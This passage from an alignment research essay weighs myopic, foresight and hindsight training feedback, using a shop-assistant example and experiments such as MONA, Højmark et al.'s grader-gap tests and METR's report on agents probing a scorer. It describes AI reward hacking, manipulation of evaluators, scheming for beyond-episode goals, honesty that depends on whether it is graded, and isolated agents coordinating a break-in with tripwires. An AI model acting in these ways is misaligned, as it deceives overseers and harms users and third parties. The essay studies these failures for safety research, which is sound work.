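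Shah replied that myopic training didn't have to give this up, because an evaluator could watch the whole course of events and then score each action separately. He added that most modern reinforcement learning algorithms already wait until an episode ends before using its rewards, so evaluating at that point would require no change to them.

Ngo answered that this would bring back the incentive myopic training was supposed to remove. Suppose an evaluator watches everything before scoring, and a series of actions manipulates them into thinking the final state is wonderful. The evaluator will approve more highly of every action in the series. Training then reinforces all of them, as ordinary training would if the evaluator gave one high reward at the end.

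Suppose an assistant sends a customer five messages over a month, and together they persuade the customer to rate a purchase at 0.9 when it is worth only 0.2. Ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 1 credits each message with 0.9. If the customer instead scores each message in hindsight, some messages may get more credit than others, but the scores are still based on the customer's belief that the purchase was worth 0.9.

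Another participant in the discussion suggested that independent errors in separate judgements may be harmless, but an error that spreads from one judgement to many can be as dangerous as the errors in ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, a customer who is wrong about the final state will make a similar mistake about all five messages.

Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "myopic". The term can mean that an action's grade doesn't depend on its observed effects, or that the training algorithm doesn't distribute credit between actions. Semi-myopia is myopic only in the second sense, and Ngo argued that protection from manipulation requires the first.

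Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over N actions shouldn't let N actions play out before evaluating them. But he thought rewards go wrong in many other ways. He argued that in the boat race where an agent circled for points, a person scoring individual moves would have disapproved of the circling. Ngo thought a person watching ordinary training carefully would have noticed it too. Ngo also admitted that he had been confused about whether looking at later states counted as myopic, and he revised his essay to separate the cases. He accepted that semi-myopia would make it easier to train capable systems but would leave the evaluator more open to manipulation.

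So neither of them claimed in the end that scoring actions separately removes the incentive to manipulate a later evaluator. Farquhar, Shah and colleagues later required in MONA that approval not depend on direct observations of an action's consequences.

Semi-myopia does have one advantage over a single final reward. If the evaluator discovers on day 30 that the assistant tampered with the survey, they can penalise that action and still reward the good advice. In Ngo's example of later evidence revealing a scheme, a system's plan changes greatly once its supervisor starts paying attention. This suggests the original plan was probably manipulative, and a penalty could discourage similar plans.

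This helps against schemes that the evaluator eventually detects. But a scheme that still fools them on day 30 earns a high grade, so training would reinforce it.

### How much foresight escapes the problem

Ngo made another argument against hindsight feedback that also applies to foresight feedback. An evaluator who grades an action in advance has to imagine what it will lead to, and might be manipulated by the future they imagine.

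He described an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To grade the first paragraph, the evaluator predicts the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favor of AI. The predicted propaganda influences the evaluator, who gives the first paragraph a slightly higher grade. Training then reinforces the planning that led to the higher grade.

The evaluator could avoid this by predicting the book only vaguely, but Ngo argued that such predictions would be too vague to train a capable system. To reward an AI for making a particular bolt months before it finishes a rocket, the evaluator needs to know that the rocket will require that bolt. He thought engineering plans usually depend more on exact details than persuasion does, so an evaluator who could follow the rocket plan could probably also predict the propaganda well enough to be swayed by it.

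He also had a formal reason to doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the same actions if the reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next possible actions a′. For example, suppose an action has an approval of 0.7, the best next action has 0.6 and γ is 1. The reward now is 0.1, and adding the 0.6 still to come gives 0.7 again. Every approval function therefore has an equivalent long-horizon reward. If an evaluator approves of whatever will collect the most berries, and predicts this correctly, the system learns the same plans as one rewarded for berries.

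Ngo noted that this equivalence assumes the system can't interfere with its own training. If it can raise its feedback at certain later steps, ordinary training rewards it for reaching those steps. Myopic training might teach it to tamper once there, but wouldn't systematically teach it to go there. The apple-collecting agents in Uesato and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly, tampering mostly when they came across the blocks by chance.

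Shah accepted the formula but saw little reason to use it, since converting approval into rewards would make the algorithm work out credit that the evaluator had already assigned. His main defense was that a slightly wrong reward could easily make it worthwhile for a system to gain power, whereas slightly wrong approval probably wouldn't, unless the evaluator approved of gaining power.

Alex Turner supported him, arguing that a dangerous plan would need many nearly independent approval judgements to fit together. Ngo replied that the judgements wouldn't be independent, because the evaluator would judge every action by the same test, whether it led to a good outcome.

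Shah's position also depended on the evaluator being more capable than the system, for example with help from other AI systems. He conceded that someone training a system more intelligent than themselves would probably have to focus on how good the consequences were. This matters because MONA is intended for systems with superhuman abilities.

Filan put Ngo's argument to Lindner in 2025. Lindner agreed that the highest-scoring strategy under myopic training could still be a long manipulative plan, but he thought training was much less likely to reach it. To him, the argument seemed to start with a model already planning against its evaluator. Training changes a model gradually, so each small change towards the plan would have to earn approval.

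Filan described a hypothetical case where hindsight grading would reward influence over the future. An AI makes chemicals, and one batch happens to be mildly toxic in a way that makes people feel good. The evaluator imagines trying it and giving a thumbs-up, so they approve of it now. A slightly more toxic batch would earn slightly more approval, and so on. Lindner couldn't say why this wouldn't happen. He said the later reward was leaking into the approval, as it would if the evaluator judged outcomes from a perfect simulator or a prediction market.

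Filan admitted that his story was unrealistic and needed an evaluator who was careless in a particular way. But evaluators who mostly predict the grade they would give later, and give it now, recreate hindsight feedback using a forecast.

The gridworld experiments give slight evidence about how much mistakes in approval matter. When Farquhar and colleagues removed approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, but it blocked the camera less often than an agent given very noisy approval. Large random errors were worse for safety than no approval, at least in that small world. The experiment didn't test the more worrying case, in which the system's own actions cause the errors.

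### An outcome decided by a frozen model

The loan task tests more directly whether outcome-based grades bring back reward hacking under myopic training. In the main version, the agent made the loan decision itself, based on its own summary.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they calculated approval for the summary. They gave the summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, and let that model accept or reject the application. They scored its decision against the supposedly correct answer, which always matched the applicant's nationality, and used the score as approval. The agent still optimised only one step.

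They checked for the hack as before, by changing only the nationality on each application. Nationality affected the agent's decisions when approval came from the frozen model's results, but not when it came from an AI rater. The agent had quickly learned to write summaries that let the applicant's nationality influence the decision.

Freezing the second model removed any incentive for the agent to coordinate with its future self. But the agent could still gain by influencing the frozen model, whose decision determined the approval. Stopping the algorithm from passing rewards back to earlier steps didn't remove this incentive, because the summary's grade itself depended on the later result.

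Another comparison shows how much the source of approval changed the summaries. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decisions for agents trained with the original version of MONA, reward fell by about half. Those agents had learned to write neutral summaries and then decide well themselves, so their summaries did little to push another model towards the rewarded answer.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as the return of multi-step reward hacking, but that label is debatable. Like the hack that ordinary training found first in the main experiment, this one works on an untrained decision-maker and needs little coordination between steps. The result is better evidence that training will exploit another decision-maker than that it will produce long schemes. The task had only two steps, and the researchers had built the data so that using nationality was rewarded.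 They didn't test whether such hacks appear when the outcome measure is mostly right.

### Fewer things to manipulate

Farquhar and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of hindsight feedback failing. They argue against Liang and colleagues that showing evaluators the outcome of an action fixes flattery, a single-step problem, but introduces an incentive for multi-step reward hacking, which is harder to detect. They therefore prefer foresight feedback for future systems.

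The strongest reply is that simulated hindsight gives the assistant much less to manipulate than real hindsight does. Liang and colleagues do not show their simulator the conversation, so the assistant's words can change the simulated month only by changing what the customer does. The assistant also gains nothing from interfering with a real survey or making a real customer less demanding, because neither affects the simulated month.

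Lindner gave Filan another reason to prefer a simulation to waiting. Suppose a simulation shows an evaluator taking the pleasant chemical and later approving of it. The evaluator watching the simulation hasn't taken the chemical and would probably be suspicious. If they waited for the real outcome, they would be grading under the chemical's influence.

That protection should also cover loyalty points, since an evaluator who sees a simulated customer accept points and then give five stars might notice the connection. It wouldn't help much with Ngo's propaganda, because reading a simulated argument can persuade someone just as well as reading a real one, and the evaluator still reads the original conversation.

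The reply is weakest on the purchase, which the assistant's words must be able to affect for the advice to be useful. This gives the shop nearly the same causal structure as the loan experiment.

| | Loan experiment | Simulated hindsight in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| What the system writes | A summary | A reply to the customer |
| Who acts on it | A frozen model | A simulated customer |
| What determines the grade | Whether the decision matches the label | How the purchase turns out, with the conversation also in view |

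In both cases, training rewards the system for getting somebody else to make the decision that scores best. This does harm in the loan task because using nationality raises the score. In the shop, the best-scoring decision is usually to buy the television that suits the customer, so the shop wants the assistant to aim for it. The incentive becomes a problem when the simulator overrates a product or the evaluator sees only part of the outcome.

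The dishwasher example shows the second problem in a chatbot trained with simulated hindsight. The chatbot's false claim steered the customer to the $950 machine, so the outcome the evaluator saw did not include the suitable $770 machine.

Advice against buying anything can be even harder to check. In Liang and colleagues' human study, people who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If training used grades like these, a chatbot could talk customers out of buying a suitable television, and no disappointing outcome would lower its grade. Oracle hindsight would fix both problems by showing what the other options would have been like, provided the simulator got them right.

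The reply works well against interference with real events and against false claims that the simulated outcome exposes, but less well against steering a customer towards a choice whose faults the simulation can't show. Neither group tested the other's method, so nobody knows whether a simulator as narrow as Liang and colleagues' would have prevented the hack in a task like the loan decision.

### What limits the incentive

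If the shop grades on day 30, the assistant gains nothing from anything that happens on day 31 or later. But it can gain by delaying problems until after the grading date. A free streaming subscription that expires on day 31 would raise the customer's satisfaction when the shop grades, and the later bill wouldn't affect the grade.

Developers could discount distant rewards instead of cutting them off. In the loyalty-scheme example, enrolment raised the day-30 rating by 0.25, but its nuisance counted for 0.02 against it on day 0. If each day's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the extra rating is worth about 0.01 on day 0, so the plain sale scores higher. If each day multiplies it by 0.95, the extra rating is worth about 0.05 and enrolment scores higher. Discounting weakens the incentive without removing it, and the result depends on the size of the later gain relative to the immediate loss.

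Farquhar and colleagues consider a firmer cutoff, in which training counts rewards for M further steps and then relies on approval:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴹr_M] + approval for the following step.

Here r₀ is the immediate reward. Rewards after step M don't count directly, but they can still have some effect. Suppose the assistant acts every day and training counts one week of rewards for each action. Rewards on day 30 shape how it behaves on day 25, and its behavior on day 25 changes the rewards that count towards an action on day 20. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect effect to be more benign than training directly for the distant reward, but they say it is hard to predict.

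With simulated hindsight, what the simulator models matters more than how many days it covers. A simulator that models only the television gives the enrolment no advantage, but one that also models customers receiving points and answering surveys could reproduce the high rating of 0.95, and training would favor the enrolment again. A more complete simulator can therefore bring back hacks that a simpler one leaves out.

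The shop could limit this by simulating a full month but showing the evaluator only certain facts, such as whether the picture is 8K and whether the set still works. That would leave out the effect of the points, but also anything else the customer came to like or dislike about the television.

The number of times the system acts before it is graded also matters. An assistant that answers only once can affect the next month only through that answer, even if the shop waits the whole month to grade it. An assistant that also handles delivery, complaints and the survey can use one action to prepare for another. If it has ten possible actions at each step, it can follow 100,000 different sequences over five steps. Most of them would be useless, but the evaluator has many more possibilities to guard against than with a single answer.

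Farquhar and colleagues tested part of this in the gridworld by using four partly transparent boxes and varying whether it took one, two or three of them to block the camera. When the hack needed more boxes, the agent could look further ahead without learning the hack. Making the grid larger didn't help in the same way, because the intended task took longer too. The benefit came from a bigger gap between the effort needed to succeed honestly and the effort needed for the hack.

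A developer outside a gridworld won't know how large that gap is, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious guess. A chatbot that describes a television once has few opportunities to interfere with its grade, even if it is graded a month later. If it stays in contact with the customer and runs the survey, the shortest hack may take less work than finding the right television.

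## Whether trained models come to care about later outcomes

If the shop grades its assistant on day 30 and lets it run the survey, training rewards tampering with the survey. Training makes well-graded behavior more common, but different motives can produce the same behavior, so the trained assistant won't necessarily want to tamper or care what happens on day 30.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and the two behaviors looked identical in training.

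Suppose three assistants all earn good day-30 grades by recommending suitable televisions. They differ only when something changes.

| What the assistant pursues | If it gets the chance to edit the survey | If the shop stops grading |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who like their television | Leaves the survey alone | Keeps recommending suitable sets |
| A high grade on day 30 | Edits it | Hard to predict |
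| Nothing, but it has a habit of matching sets to requests | Probably leaves it alone | Keeps recommending suitable sets |

### What both sides accepted in 2020

Ngo and Shah disagreed about whether myopic training was worthwhile, but they agreed that it doesn't necessarily produce a myopic model. Approval on day 0 is useful only if the approver considers the outcome on day 30, so training reinforces reasoning that predicts which television will please the customer in a month, much as training on later rewards would.

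Thinking about what will happen next month is different from wanting a particular outcome. The assistant might be looking for the answer the evaluator will approve of, or the one that will leave the customer happy in a month. If the evaluator forecasts well, both aims lead to the same recommendation, so the grades will be the same either way. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on how myopic agents might still deceive people, also distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking, but describes the exact nature of myopic thinking as unclear.

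This weakens one argument against hindsight grading, because critics can't assume that a model will come to care about later outcomes if it is graded on day 30 but not if it is graded on day 0. But Shah's main defense of myopic training was about what training rewards, and the agreement doesn't affect that defense. Grading on day 30 would reinforce the loyalty scheme even if the assistant had no goals.

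Ngo also doubted that agents would learn to want to tamper by being rewarded for tampering. Getting into the code that computes a reward is hard if developers take basic precautions, so an agent that managed it during training would probably already have been trying to. Manipulating people is different, because an agent can do it slightly, get slightly more reward, and gradually do more of it. He thought this was about as much of a problem for myopic training, if that training produced equally capable agents.

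### Goals that reach past the grade

Carlsmith sorts a model's possible goals by whether they reach beyond the incentivized episode, the period whose consequences training pushes the model to consider. If the shop grades on day 30, wanting a good grade that day is a within-episode goal, while wanting the shop to dominate the market in ten years is a beyond-episode goal. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it pretends to be aligned during training so that it can gain power later. A model needs a beyond-episode goal to have a reason to do this.

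Longer episodes don't directly train models to care about what happens after the episode ends. A grade can't depend on events that come after it, so training never penalizes a model for ignoring outcomes ten years later, though it does penalize a model for giving up reward during the episode to improve them. Carlsmith points out that this is true whether episodes last five minutes or a month.

A model that cares only about its reward will behave more like a schemer as the episode gets longer. If its reward is final after five minutes, it has little use for money or allies and no reason to hide anything afterwards. If the reward arrives after a month, money and allies can help it, and it has a reason to hide any trick it used, because people who discover the trick on day 20 can still correct the grade. It has no reason to hide the trick after day 30, but that doesn't help anyone trying to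 catch it before then.

Carlsmith also suspects that long episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long consequences will have practice reasoning about the distant effects of its actions and will be better at predicting them, so it will already have many of the habits a schemer needs. He also has an intuition that a model used to caring about outcomes over a month would more readily start caring about the indefinite future, but he calls it very hazy and doesn't know how to justify it. No experiments support any of these arguments.

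Part of the argument also counts against foresight feedback. Suppose an evaluator grades a company's AI today on how much its work seems likely to raise profits in three years. The model gets its reward immediately, but the evaluator is trying to make it care about profits three years away. If that works, the model has a beyond-episode goal, and the grading period doesn't limit how far ahead that goal extends. Carlsmith adds that such predictions are probably noisier than a reward based on real consequences. Someone grading after three years could see harm done in earning the profits. An evaluator grading today might foresee the profits but miss the harm, and so fail to notice that they were reinforcing the wrong long-term goal.

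Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that want high reward for the whole episode from models that want only a high return on their current action. The distinction matters for methods that score actions separately. When one reward arrives at the end, as is standard for language models, the two kinds of model behave identically. MONA favors the model that cares about one action at a time, though it may also produce a mix of other drives. Redwood thinks such a model might be safer, because taking over the world in a single action would be nearly impossible. Semi-myopia would presumably favor a similar model, but one that cares how each action will be judged a month later.

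Redwood Research also raises the more speculative possibility that a model which cares about rewards far in the future might help other AIs take over because it expects them to reward it retroactively. As one precaution, Redwood suggests deleting the records of an AI monitor's work so that nobody can train on them later. A developer that grades outputs on day 30 can't delete them right away, because it needs the records for at least a month.

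### A button that costs the next episode

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a simple way to think about testing for myopia. In each episode, an agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing earns 1 point in the current episode and loses 10 points in the next. An agent that always presses gets −9 per episode after the first, and one that never presses gets 0. A myopic agent, which counts only the current episode, should still press, because any penalty in that episode comes from a press in the previous one. An agent should refrain only if it gives the next episode more than a tenth of the weight it gives the current one.

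The essay treats deception as giving up reward now to get more later. Leaving the button alone is therefore the worrying choice, and the goal is to find agents that reliably press it.

But an agent can leave the button alone without caring about later episodes. It might reason that the previous agent thinks exactly as it does. If it refrains, the previous agent probably refrained too, so it loses 1 point but avoids a penalty of 10. Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. If pressing takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth episode, and an agent sees more than a 10% chance that it is one of them, refraining is in its own immediate interest. An agent could also just have the goal of not pressing the button.

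A single choice therefore can't establish what goal an agent has. Pressing doesn't show that an agent is safe either, since a myopic agent can still have a harmful goal.

### Small learners that gave up present reward

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran tests of this kind on very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their experiments are six years old and provide little evidence about how often large language models would do the same, but they show how training can produce behavior that its designers thought they had ruled out.

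In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these payoffs:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more in the current round but reduces its reward in the next round by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to zero, so the agent should have learned to defect. It did learn to defect when trained with an ordinary policy gradient algorithm.

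They then added a second layer of training, called population-based training, in which several agents learned in parallel. The program regularly replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of agents from the top 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own learning still didn't account for the future, but agents that had cooperated in the previous round had higher scores when the program chose which to copy.

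The Q-learning agents had no second layer, yet they mostly cooperated in three of five runs. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that came with it, and the agents tended to repeat their previous action. Cooperating after cooperating earned 0 and defecting after defecting earned −0.5, so the estimated value of cooperation could be as high as that of defection.

In the policy gradient version, the agent was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting, so it couldn't have wanted anything. Sacrificing present reward for later reward is therefore weak evidence of a long-term goal, at least in a system this simple.

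Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommendations changed what users liked and how often they came back. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and by more. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Among less accurate ones, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

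Rotating the learners among copies of the environment meant that when one learner gave up reward, another got the benefit. This largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well on the simulated news site.

A shop could unintentionally add a second layer of selection by grading every chat on day 0 but keeping whichever version of the assistant has the happiest customers each month. The monthly choice would then favor anything that raises later ratings, including loyalty points. Choosing among a few versions is much weaker selection than the experiments used, but it means prompt grading doesn't guarantee a short horizon.

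### Models that side with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether large models pursue their grades. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Asking the model or reading its reasoning isn't enough to measure this, because a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down, as they point out in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

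They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = (comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (comprehensions when the grader prefers loops),

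with each term a percentage. If the first copy used comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 70 points. Because the other authority always wanted the opposite, a model that sided with that authority would have a negative gap.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap grew between the early and late versions, but it stayed small when the articles set two other authorities against each other. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

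The effect extended beyond coding style to honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The late version of o3 was much more likely than the early one to let its honesty depend on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A second honesty test showed the same pattern. Such a model could pass an honesty test because it thinks its honesty is being graded, but lie when it thinks it isn't.

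Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic, whose monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. But a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it. Højmark and colleagues' definition also doesn't specify whether a model values the grade for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal. A beyond-episode goal would matter most in the second case, and the grader gap can't show whether a model has one.

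### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

The agents were supposed to exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents worked out how to generate the flags anyway, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up that check. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated shared ideas on a message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

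These agents acted as if they cared a great deal about how the test would score them. But some of what they did is hard to explain as each agent pursuing its own score. Agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to help the others, and some set up tripwires that sent back information about the scorer after their own runs had ended. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. But the agents that organised these experiments often recruited others with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose.

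None of this tests delayed grading. The agents were trying to influence a scorer they expected to judge their transcripts, and nobody compared them with agents whose grades depended on events weeks later. METR's investigation also didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, so it can't show whether rewards for later outcomes contributed.

### Habits without a wish for reward

Some researchers think reward shapes a model's habits without making it want reward. Alex Turner, for example, has argued that trained systems generally don't try to maximise reward. A high rating on day 30 makes the assistant more likely to repeat what it did on day 0, even if it has no idea the rating exists. Turner makes an exception for systems that explicitly search for the plan with the highest reward.

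On this view, an assistant trained on day-30 ratings might enrol every customer in the loyalty scheme because high grades had followed enrolment. This would still be a reward hack, but it would end if the shop closed the scheme, whereas an assistant that wanted high ratings would look for another way to get them. Late grading would then be about as dangerous as the hacks it reinforced, and the shop could look for those. Redwood Research also suspects that such rote hacks are less dangerous, because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar circumstances.

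Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can reward-hack from habit, for instance by always marking difficult tests to be skipped. But a model that wrote comprehensions only from habit wouldn't switch to loops when it believed the grader preferred them. Their results therefore suggest that habit isn't the full explanation, at least for the models with large gaps. Turner could reply that doing whatever a grader seems to want is itself a habit. If so, the habit carries over to new graders and tasks, which makes it nearly as worrying as a goal.

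### Longer grading horizons

None of these experiments directly tests whether a longer grading horizon gives a model longer-term goals. That would require training copies of a model that differ only in how long the evaluator waits, then checking how far ahead each copy plans in new situations. The MONA gridworld experiments did vary the horizon, and the agent blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. But they tested the agent on the task it had trained on, where a habit and a goal can produce the same behavior.

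A version of the button could help test this. Suppose the shop trains one assistant on day-0 grades and another on day-30 grades, then lets both offer something neither could offer before: a free subscription that pleases customers until a bill arrives on day 31. An assistant that wants a high day-30 grade should start offering it. One that cares about customers beyond day 30 shouldn't, and one that has only learned habits would have no particular reason to.

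Researchers could also adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by training one copy of a model on articles about graders who score immediately and another on articles about graders who wait a month. If only the second copy began planning for day 30, its planning horizon would depend on its beliefs about grading. A developer could then lengthen a model's horizon by letting it learn that grades now come later, even before it received any late grades.
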